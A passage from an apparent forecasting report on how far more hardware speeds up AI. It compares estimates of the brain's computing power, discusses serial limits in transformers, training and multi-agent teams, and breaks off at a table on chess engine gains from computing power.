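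The senses take in far more information than a person's behavior expresses. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behavior at about 100 million to one. A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, transmits about ten bits per second, the same rate as the whole person's behavior.

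Some of this gap comes from how the rate is defined. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly notes that the measure for the cube includes the decision to turn a face but not the control of grip, joints and touch that carries it out. Jiang also leaves open whether plans or meanings flow faster inside the brain than behavior reveals.

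The rate is also a poor guide to how much computing the brain does. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about five bits, or less than 0.03 bits per second, though the player's brain is far from idle. The refractory period is better evidence that part of thinking is serial, although that evidence comes from very simple tasks.

The cause of the bottleneck is also unclear. Zheng and Meister doubt that a shortage of neurons keeps the brain from doing more at once. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings about simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimeter of cortex. A fruit fly manages flight, navigation and courtship with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister suggest that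 thinking may have inherited its limit from the first nervous systems, which steered one body toward one source of food, but they don't consider the question settled. They also warn that researchers usually study regions like the prefrontal cortex with very simple tasks, which could make the activity there look simpler than it is.

### From a parallel brain to parallel thinking

If the bottleneck is an accident of evolution, AI designers could leave it out. Zheng and Meister observe that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and that a player who could follow all the lines at once would have a powerful advantage. A computer can divide those lines among its processors. If the bottleneck is such an accident, the brain is less parallel than it could be, and an argument based on the brain understates what more hardware could do.

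The bottleneck may instead arise because, in some problems, each idea depends on the one before. More hardware can then shorten each step or let it draw on more knowledge, but the steps must still happen in sequence. Most real work probably contains both kinds of problem, and neuroscience gives no estimate of the proportions.

The inference is safer for an emulation, at least where speed is concerned. All of its neurons update at each step of simulated time, so extra processors can share the work of each step, and the slow sequence of thoughts runs faster along with everything else. But an accurate emulation would also reproduce the bottleneck, so extra processors would not let it follow two conversations at once. That would require running a second copy or changing the design.

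### Counting the brain's operations

Bostrom got his upper figure for brain-scale computation by multiplying four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron signals another, and the formula counts each bit sent through one as an operation, which is a convention rather than a measurement. Bostrom thought the true value couldn't be much higher but might be much lower. Two of his inputs look high compared with Zheng and Meister's figures of about 10^14 synapses in the whole brain and typically a few signals per second from a neuron in the cortex. With 10^14 synapses, three signals per second and Bostrom's five bits per signal, the result is 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Bostrom also acknowledged that tracking the timing of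 signals to the millisecond would raise an unoptimized estimate tenfold.

Moravec based his figure of 10^14 instructions per second on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because computer-vision programs already performed a task similar to its detection of edges and motion. He estimated that matching the retina took about 10^9 instructions per second and that the brain was about 100,000 times as large. Scaling by size is the weak step, because the retina repeats about 100 types of cell across the visual field, and the rest of the brain may do much more or much less useful computing for its size. Bostrom expected evolution to have optimized a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought, so he expected the retina, if anything, to have less redundancy than the cortex. If he was right, scaling up from the retina gives too high a figure.

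Bostrom's two figures also correspond to different programs. The lower one, 10^14 operations per second, requires a programmer to replace each group of about 1,000 neurons with something that does the same job using much less computation. He noted that people might learn how to do this only after they had built a whole artificial brain without that shortcut. The first human-level AI could then need 10^17 operations per second and a later version 10^14. That thousandfold gain would come from software, which the growth claim holds fixed during this period.

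Simulating the brain in more detail takes far more computing power. In their 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simplified spiking neurons and 10^22 for the detailed electrical behavior of each cell. Tracking the cell's chemistry raised the figure to 10^25, and simulating individual molecules raised it to 10^43. The highest figures are of little use as estimates of what intelligence needs. Someone emulating a brain might have to include all that detail because they don't know which parts matter, whereas an AI designer can leave out anything that doesn't affect performance.

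AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its communication performance with that of supercomputers. It used a benchmark called TEPS, which measures how quickly a machine can follow the links in a large network, and arrived at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The benchmark measures something the brain is good at, but converting the result to FLOP/s assumes that the brain balances communication and arithmetic as a supercomputer does.

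The broadest review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

The mechanistic method estimates how much computing it takes to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Its main step, like Bostrom's, is to multiply the 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses each second by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible, with the stronger considerations pointing toward lower numbers.

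The functional method, which Moravec used, starts with a part of the brain that machines can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because it is unclear how much of that part's work the machine reproduces. Estimates from the visual cortex weakly supported the mechanistic range. Some neural-network models of retinal cells suggested higher figures, but he considered these even weaker evidence.

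The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit on its computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain can therefore erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting that into a ceiling on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to match it. Carlsmith thought that matching the brain was unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this ceiling, though he didn't consider the method conclusive.

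He discussed the communication method only briefly and did not vet its estimates. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10%. He acknowledged that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures, and neuroscience has no consensus on the matter. Epoch AI still assumed 10^15 FLOP/s per brain in its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers in late 2025.

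| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Moravec, scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, modeling the brain's mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| AI Impacts, communication benchmark | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Bostrom, neurons × synapses × signals × bits | 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simplified spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical behavior | 10^22 |

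None of these estimates is the minimum that intelligence requires, because a program may work differently from a brain. They also cover only the computation needed to run a mind, and training one can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^10 FLOP to run on one picture and 10^19 to train.

A brain simulation can run out of memory before it runs out of processing speed, although Bostrom expected speed to be the harder requirement. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Zheng and Meister put the brain's storage capacity at no more than about 50 terabytes, based on 10^14 synapses at five bits each. They calculate that genes and a century of learning could supply only about five gigabytes,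 although that depends on their low estimate of how much information people take in. An efficient program might therefore need far less memory than a simulation of brain tissue.

### What the disagreement is worth in years

A factor of 1,000 is only about ten doublings. The table converts some of the gaps into waiting time at the three doubling times used earlier: nine months for total AI chip sales, 18 months for the pace Bostrom assumed, and 1.7 years for performance per dollar.

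| Gap between estimates | Factor | 9 months | 18 months | 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec to Bostrom (10^14 to 10^17) | 1,000 | 7.5 years | 15 years | 17 years |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range (10^13 to 10^17) | 10,000 | 10 years | 20 years | 23 years |
| Carlsmith's middle figure to his high one (10^15 to 10^21) | 1 million | 15 years | 30 years | 34 years |
| Carlsmith's middle figure to detailed emulation (10^15 to 10^22) | 10 million | 17 years | 35 years | 40 years |

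Bostrom made the same conversion in 1998. He expected the best supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 in about 2015 or 2024, depending on whether computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months.

In a calculation last updated in 2020, AI Impacts estimated when hardware would match the brain at the cost of a human worker. It assumed a wage of about $100 an hour and hardware that lasts three years, which comes to $2.6 million per machine. Under the slow price trend of the time, a tenfold improvement about every 16 years, its estimates of the brain's computing power and of hardware prices put the date anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Under the long-run trend, a tenfold improvement every four years, the same inputs put it anywhere from about three and a half years in the past to ten and a half in the future. Uncertainty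 about the pace of hardware improvement therefore mattered as much as uncertainty about the brain.

The choice of estimate can also determine whether a forecaster expects a hardware overhang or a slow catch-up. Suppose the software arrives when a project has a machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the machine can run 1,000 minds in real time, and there is an overhang. If a mind needs 10^21 FLOP/s, the machine can run only one, at a thousandth of human speed, and the slow catch-up begins. Under Carlsmith's probabilities, the first case is much more likely, as long as the software is about as efficient as his estimates assume.

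### What a bigger brain buys

Comparing brains of different sizes might show how intelligence grows with hardware. People with larger brains tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 in a single study of 13,608 British adults, which was preregistered and so left less room for selective reporting.

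Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in test scores that goes with variation in brain size, which is about 6% in the first case and under 4% in the second. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score three or four points higher. Extending that relationship to a brain twice the normal size would be a guess, since almost nobody in the samples has a brain anywhere near that large.

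Even within the normal range, the correlation may not measure the effect of extra brain tissue. Good nutrition in childhood could increase both brain size and test scores. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average scores, so other features of the brain can offset any effect of volume. Test scores also have the same defect as the AI indices discussed earlier. They rank people, so a score of 130 doesn't represent 30% more intelligence than a score of 100.

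Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of brain sizes. Neuron counts measure hardware better than volume does, because some animals pack their neurons far more densely than others. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and 257 billion in an African elephant's. But nearly 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans.

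Counting only cortical neurons ranks humans above elephants, as expected, but apparently below at least one whale. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Perhaps whales are more intelligent than tests have shown, or perhaps each of their neurons does less computation. A researcher can always find some measure that puts humans first, but choosing it for that reason assumes the relation between brains and intelligence that the measure was meant to test.

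Of the available comparisons, the one between chimpanzees and humans most strongly supports the importance of hardware. Human brains are built on a similar plan to chimpanzee brains and are about three times as large, a difference of less than two doublings. Chimpanzees use simple tools and humans build computers, so returns to hardware would be very large if brain size explained the difference. However, the two lineages have been separate for millions of years, and humans also acquired language, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing, mathematics or cities, so much of the difference between modern humans and chimpanzees accumulated without any increase in hardware.

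Mammalian brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet Jiang reports that their rhythms have similar frequencies in large and small species. One proposed explanation is that a few thick, fast fibers compensate for the longer distances in a big brain. Another is that the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work in much the same way in all mammals. It is fairly clear, then, that larger brains use their extra neurons to do more at once rather than to run faster, and some of their extra wiring to avoid slowing down.

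## How far thinking can be divided among many processors

Larger brains do more at once without running faster, and adding processors to a computer can have the same effect. The time this saves depends on how much of the work has to be done in order.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the serial part of a program limits what more processors can do for it. Suppose that n processors can share a fraction f of the work, and that the rest has to run on one processor. The program then runs faster than it would on a single processor by a factor of

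1/((1 − f) + f/n)

The serial part, 1 − f, takes the same time no matter how many processors there are. The formula is generous to the parallel part, because it assumes that the processors divide it perfectly and lose no time communicating. It gives these speedups:

| Processors | 90% parallel | 99% parallel | 99.99% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |
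| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 9,901 |

A program that is 99% parallel runs about 91 times faster on 1,000 processors than on one, and about 100 times faster on a million. If the number of processors doubles every nine months, it grows a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. Starting from one processor, the program would become about 91 times faster over that period and only another 10% faster over the next seven and a half years.

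The first human-level AI would probably start well along this curve, because its makers would already be running it on as many processors as they could afford. If it were 99% parallel and used 1,000 processors, adding more could never make it more than 10% faster. If it were 99.99% parallel, adding more could make it up to 11 times faster. So a forecast of its speed depends heavily on the fraction of its work that must be done serially, which nobody can measure until the program exists.

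John Gustafson replied that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems, a point Sotala used in his argument about working memory. Suppose a job has one hour of serial work and 99 hours of parallel work. On 1,000 processors it takes about an hour and six minutes, so Amdahl's speedup is 91. But the owner could keep the machine running for the original 100 hours and enlarge the parallel part. After one hour of serial work, the remaining 99 hours would supply 99,000 processor-hours of parallel work. A single processor would need 99,001 hours for the enlarged job, so the speedup is 990.

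The two results are consistent, because Amdahl held the job fixed and Gustafson held the time fixed. Amdahl's law limits how soon a mind can reach the same conclusion. Gustafson's reply suggests that, in the same time, it could consider about a thousand times as many possibilities. Neither law covers how much this would improve the conclusion, which depends on the problem.

### Problems with no known shortcut

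Amdahl's law applies to a particular program, and a better program for the same problem might have a smaller serial part. But some problems seem to need many steps done one after another, whichever program is used.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to illustrate why some problems are harder to divide among processors than others. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but has to work through a hard one in order because its squares depend on each other. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

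Liu and colleagues define the distinction precisely using circuits of simple logic gates arranged in layers. All the gates in a layer work at the same time, so the number of layers is the number of serial steps. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved by circuits whose number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in that length. For an input of a million items, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so a circuit with as many layers as the square of the logarithm would have about 400. They call any other problem inherently serial.

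Rule 110 is an example of a computation that appears hard to divide among processors. It consists of a row of cells that are each on or off, and eight fixed rules determine each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbors. The rules are simple, but no one knows a general way to find the millionth row without working through the rows before it. Predicting the motion of colliding billiard balls has the same difficulty, because a suitable arrangement of balls and walls can imitate any computer. Designers can often reduce the number of steps a circuit must do in sequence by having it do more at once, but the number of simultaneous operations may have to grow exponentially, which soon takes more processors than anyone could build.

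All this rests on the unproved but widely held belief that some problems with efficient serial solutions have no efficient parallel ones. Liu and colleagues go further and propose that much of what people want from AI, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, is inherently serial. If so, progress on these tasks requires more serial computation.

They acknowledge two weaknesses in this hypothesis. The theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and easier to compute in parallel. Both points matter for human-level AI, since people don't solve the hardest cases exactly. The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect some serial work in any capable mind, but we can't infer from it whether that work is 10% of the total or 0.01%.

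### Steps inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that suits parallel hardware well. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. It can process all the tokens within a layer at the same time, but it must finish each layer before starting the next. A model with 100 layers therefore does a few hundred serial operations to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

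A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that, under standard conjectures, such a transformer can't reliably tell whether a route connects two points in a large network, or track a simple machine through a long series of state changes. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results on transformers without written reasoning point to the same limit.

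A chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit. Each new token goes back in as input, so it can carry an intermediate result into another pass through all the layers. How much this adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰ |
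| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at best, and still not finding routes in a network of one-way links |
| In proportion to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results apply to idealized transformers with the best possible parameters, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical. Still, the results show that long written reasoning can do something a single pass can't.

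The added power comes from serial computation. If a 100-layer model writes 10,000 tokens, it runs through a million layers one after another. Extra processors can shorten each pass by sharing the arithmetic inside it, but they can't start on the last token before the model has written the earlier ones. Repeating a calculation many times doesn't always add this power. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, refine their output over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a network within TC⁰ stays within TC⁰ however many rounds it runs.

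Transformers roughly resemble the brain in how they use sequential steps. A person names a picture in at most about 100 neural steps, and a transformer gives an immediate answer in a similar number of layers. For harder questions, both take longer and work through a sequence of thoughts.

### Training one model on many chips

Training also has serial steps. In each gradient step, the network processes a batch of text, calculates how to change its parameters to reduce its errors, and changes them slightly. Each step starts from the parameters the last one produced. Within a step, the text passes through the layers in order, and then the corrections pass through them in reverse.

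Engineers can divide the rest of the work by giving different chips different parts of the batch, different parts of each layer's arithmetic, or different layers. Some models also contain "experts", subnetworks that each handle part of the text, and these can go on different chips too. The training run for the language model Falcon-180B split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the arithmetic within each layer 8 ways, so it used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

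A larger batch gives more chips something to do and makes each step more accurate, so training needs fewer steps. But there are diminishing returns. In a model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, take from earlier work by McCandlish and colleagues, the progress made in one step is

maximum progress / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the batch size and b_noise measures how much the calculated change varies from one sample of text to another. With very small batches, doubling the batch doubles the progress. A batch equal to b_noise achieves half the maximum progress, one ten times as large achieves 91%, and one a hundred times as large achieves 99%. If each chip handles a fixed amount of text, this is Amdahl's law in different notation. Returns begin to fall sharply at the critical batch size, which equals b_noise in this model. *How to Allocate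 Your Tokens?* (2026) warns that training with the largest feasible batch can be a poor choice if that batch is above the critical size.

The critical batch size grows as training gets longer, so longer runs can use more chips. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it rises roughly as the 0.47 power of the number of training tokens, and *Power Lines* (2025) also found a power law. Model size by itself hardly affects the critical batch size, according to the summary of Zhang's results in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). With an exponent of 0.47, ten times as many tokens allow a batch about three times as large. The number of steps still has to rise about 3.4-fold, so bigger runs also have more serial work.

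Eventually the steps take too long however many chips there are. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the calculation. Assume that the model has 120 layers, each needing two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and that communication takes at least 9 microseconds each time. A gradient step then takes at least

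4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

About 1.8 billion steps of that length fit in three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run can process about 7 × 10^15 tokens. Under a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. Under these assumptions, a larger run can't finish in three months, whatever its budget. The limit on training compute grows with the square of the time allowed, so six months would quadruple it.

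Efficiency falls long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that chips would begin to spend too much time waiting for data in three-month training runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond that point, adding chips still helps, but the cluster's useful work rises only as about the two-thirds or three-quarters power of their number. This is the power law C = kH^a from the start of the report, with a between 0.67 and 0.75. If hardware doubled every nine months, useful training work would then double every 12 to 13.5 months. Adding chips stops helping once communication delays become the limit.

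These thresholds are very sensitive to the batch size. Zhang's results, which appeared a few days before Epoch AI published its article, move the drop in efficiency from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. They should also move the absolute limit well beyond 2 × 10^31 FLOP, since that limit grows with the square of the batch size. The even faster growth in batch size reported by the AI company DeepSeek would keep training efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. Better hardware helps less, as communication delays ten times shorter and the fastest type of link between all the chips would extend efficient training to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

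The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If runs grow fivefold each year, they will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a little over two years and 3 × 10^30 in about five and a half. Companies may run out of money before then, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. The serial part of training is therefore unlikely to stop companies from using more chips in the next few years, especially if the later batch-size results hold for the largest models.

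### Many attempts at one question

The easiest way to use more processors on a question is to have a model attempt it many times. If each attempt independently has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. A model that solves it 0.01% of the time needs 10,000 attempts for the same chance.

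This arithmetic explains why repeated sampling often has logarithmic returns. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that the model solves about once in 10 attempts, once in 100, once in 1,000 and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds about the same number of solved problems. Real returns tend to be no better. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once a model has solved the easy problems, each new one often takes exponentially more computing power, until progress stalls at any practical budget.

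Using many parallel attempts also requires a way to pick out the right answer. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as they drew more samples, but the results of majority voting and automatic scoring leveled off. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

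Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much this matters for recent models. They gave 100 programming problems to each of five inexpensive models, making 500 cases. With a single attempt each, the models solved 419. The researchers then had each model write three programs per problem, and at least one was correct in 457 cases. How many of these became correct submissions depended on the way of choosing:

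| How the final program was chosen | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The model judges its own three programs | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first program if the judge returns nothing usable | 437 |
| The program that passes most of the examples in the problem statement | 453 |

When the models selected from their own programs, three attempts gave worse results than one. Much of the loss came from cases where the selection step produced no usable choice. Simple checks against the examples, which required no additional model output, recovered almost all of the loss.

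Mathematics had no comparable check. Among 292 sets of three answers, judging gave 186 correct submissions and voting gave 182, a difference that could be chance. With three attempts and a judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the inexpensive models, went from 46 correct answers out of 60 to 52, but its cost per problem rose from 5 cents to 18 at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right with a single attempt at each problem, for 10 cents per problem, so a customer who wanted better answers would have done better to buy the stronger model than more attempts from the weaker one.

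Three attempts are too few to show what thousands would do, but the programming results suggest that large numbers of attempts are most useful on problems whose answers a computer can check with little computation. Repeated attempts also work only if a failed attempt does no harm, since an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't simply start again.

### Longer reasoning or more attempts

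A user with a fixed budget can instead let the model think for longer. The theory of transformers suggests that some problems need this. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) looked for a problem where thinking longer would make a large difference. In the simplest version, a model receives a scrambled list of links that form two separate paths, and must identify which of two endpoints is on the same path as a given starting point.

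The researchers analyzed a simplified reasoner that looks up the neighbors of one point at each step. If it can follow the whole path, it always gets the right answer. If its number of lookups is less than about half the number of points on a path, it is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. A majority vote among a million such attempts is also right only half the time. In a more complicated network with many junctions, short chains of reasoning do very slightly better than chance, but the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The researchers saw a similar pattern in tests with real language models, where a small cut in the length of reasoning could require a large increase in the number of attempts.

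That problem was chosen to show this effect, so it is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs. Tests on more ordinary tasks give mixed results. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared repeated revision of one answer with voting among separate answers, using equal numbers of tokens on difficult science questions. Revision was 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points better at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model had to carry out a long series of simple steps without mistakes. Voting at each turn helped only slightly, much less than letting the model reason before it answered.

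Two other studies found that parallel attempts worked better than one long chain of reasoning. In *ParaThinker* (2025), the accuracy of a single chain stopped improving as its token budget grew. A vote among 64 chains of up to 32,000 tokens each, about 2 million tokens in total, was far more accurate than a single chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced three fairly small models to continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop, and their accuracy fell. Running several lines of reasoning in parallel gave better results.

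The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The test that favored revision stopped at 16,000 tokens, about half the length of each chain in the 64-way vote. Plausibly, a model first needs enough serial steps to solve the problem at all, and after that extra attempts help more than extra length. The experiment with "Wait" is also better evidence about interrupting a model than about training one to reason for longer. Several short chains also take less computation than one very long chain with the same total number of tokens, because the computation a transformer needs to refer back to its own text grows with the square of the text's length.

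Parallel hardware therefore keeps helping only when the serial reasoning is already long enough. If a problem requires a chain of a million tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the answer takes almost three hours. A second computer can produce another answer in that time, but it can't make the first one arrive sooner unless it helps write each token faster.

### Teams of agents

A team of agents can divide a task, with each agent running its own copy of a model on one part, whereas independent attempts all repeat the same work. Amdahl's law applies here too, but the agents also have to coordinate, so *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies the number of agents by an efficiency factor. If agents can share 80% of a job and work at 80% efficiency, two agents finish it 1.43 times as fast as one, four agents 2.22 times and 16 agents 3.81 times. The speedup can't exceed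 five times, however many agents are added. If efficiency falls to 40%, two agents take longer than one. These figures illustrate the formula and aren't measurements of real teams.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a controlled comparison of single agents and four kinds of team. They used six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. The teams had up to four agents. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a final step merged their results. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. Each team had about the same total budget as the single agent it was compared with, so each member had a smaller budget.

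Teams did best on financial analysis, where the average score rose 81% with a coordinator, from 0.349 to 0.631. One agent could look at regulatory news while another read company filings and a third considered the effects on operations. A single agent had to do all this one step at a time and often ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough.

Teams did worst on planning tasks in Minecraft, where every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% below the single agent. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, one agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall, in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither was really a separate job, and used much of its budget on messages. Across all six sets of tasks, using a team made almost no difference on average (−0.3%).

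Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents tend to hurt when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold should be treated with caution because their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results. The Minecraft tasks also combined a high single-agent score with a strict order of steps, so it is hard to tell which of the two made extra agents hurt. On a set of office tasks where the single agent scored 63%, agents that talked to each other did slightly better than one alone.

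Because the budgets were equal, the study tests whether dividing a fixed amount of computing power among agents is worthwhile, not what happens when the owner buys more. It also didn't measure time. As *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out, the 81% gain was in the success rate, and a team's speed depends on how long its slowest member takes plus the time to hand out and combine the work.

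Other studies let the total budget grow. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) notes that earlier teams of coding agents often got worse as they grew, because agents working on separate copies of a project made conflicting changes. Its system resolves each conflict as it arises, while the agent still has the relevant details. As the maximum team size rose from two to eight, scores on 16 software projects improved with each increase, and the total cost rose from $199 to $429. The work took about 13 hours at every team size, so the larger teams produced better software in about the same time, which is closer to Gustafson's result than to a speedup.

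*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested groups of up to 128 agents. On a standard set of software repairs, scores leveled off after eight agents. On a test of finding information in a large collection of documents, eight agents took about 5.4 times as many turns in total as one agent, or about two-thirds as many turns each. If turns took equally long and all the agents worked at once, eight times the hardware would have produced a better answer about 1.5 times as fast.

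Dividing a task well can greatly extend the useful range. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and prove them correct, splitting each proof into smaller goals. Giving more calls to one team worked better than starting a second, separate team up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, the figure was about 22. Formal proofs suit this method unusually well because their parts are clearly separate and a computer can check each one.

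For agents that do AI research, *AIRA_2* (2026) models performance using the logarithm of the number of agents multiplied by the logarithm of the time they have. Once there are more than a few agents, each doubling of their number adds about the same amount to that product. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns built in, so it reflects their expectations as well as their data. It still fits the general pattern in these studies, where the first few agents account for most of the improvement unless the task divides very cleanly.

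### What the brain's parallelism proves

The brain shows that some highly parallel algorithm reaches human level with only a few hundred serial steps per second. This is good evidence for the slow catch-up in the forecast. A mind running at a hundredth of human speed on a few thousand chips would have far fewer processors than a brain has neurons. Each chip would do the work of millions of neurons in turn, and additional chips could take over some of that work. Amdahl's law would leave plenty of room to speed the mind up this way, at least if the chips could communicate fast enough.

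No brain thinks much faster than a person's, so brains don't show that thinking can be divided among many processors at higher speeds. An emulation has to finish each step of simulated time before it begins the next. If its processors exchange signals once per simulated millisecond, and each exchange takes the 9 microseconds that Epoch AI assumed for training, the emulation can't run at more than about 110 times human speed, however many processors it has. If it needs an exchange every tenth of a simulated millisecond, the limit is about 11 times human speed. Special hardware could communicate faster, but Hanson's range, in which cost stays proportional to speed, extends to a million times human speed. At that speed, one exchange per simulated millisecond would mean one every nanosecond, in which time light travels only 30 centimeters.

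The argument is weaker still for an AI that doesn't work like a brain. Today's models do their hardest thinking in long chains of text, and the brain's structure doesn't tell us how much of that text a future model could write in parallel. The brain does show that one brain's worth of parallel processors can be enough for human-level thinking, but not what a single mind could do with ten times as many.

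## What more computing power bought in chess, Go and other calculations

Chess is the closest precedent for software that already worked and then ran on better machines. A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by looking ahead through possible continuations and judging the positions it reaches. An engine could play a full game by 1957, and later machines let engines look further ahead and judge positions more carefully. Players' numerical ratings make it possible to compare strength with computing power over six decades.

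The way game programs search gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from more computing power. If each side has 10 possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. A program therefore needs a hundred times the computing power to look two moves further ahead. Real engines skip most of the bad moves, but the number of positions they examine still grows exponentially with depth.

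### Five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019, and their Elo ratings come from games against people until 2006 and between programs after that. For each field, the researchers fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

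| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
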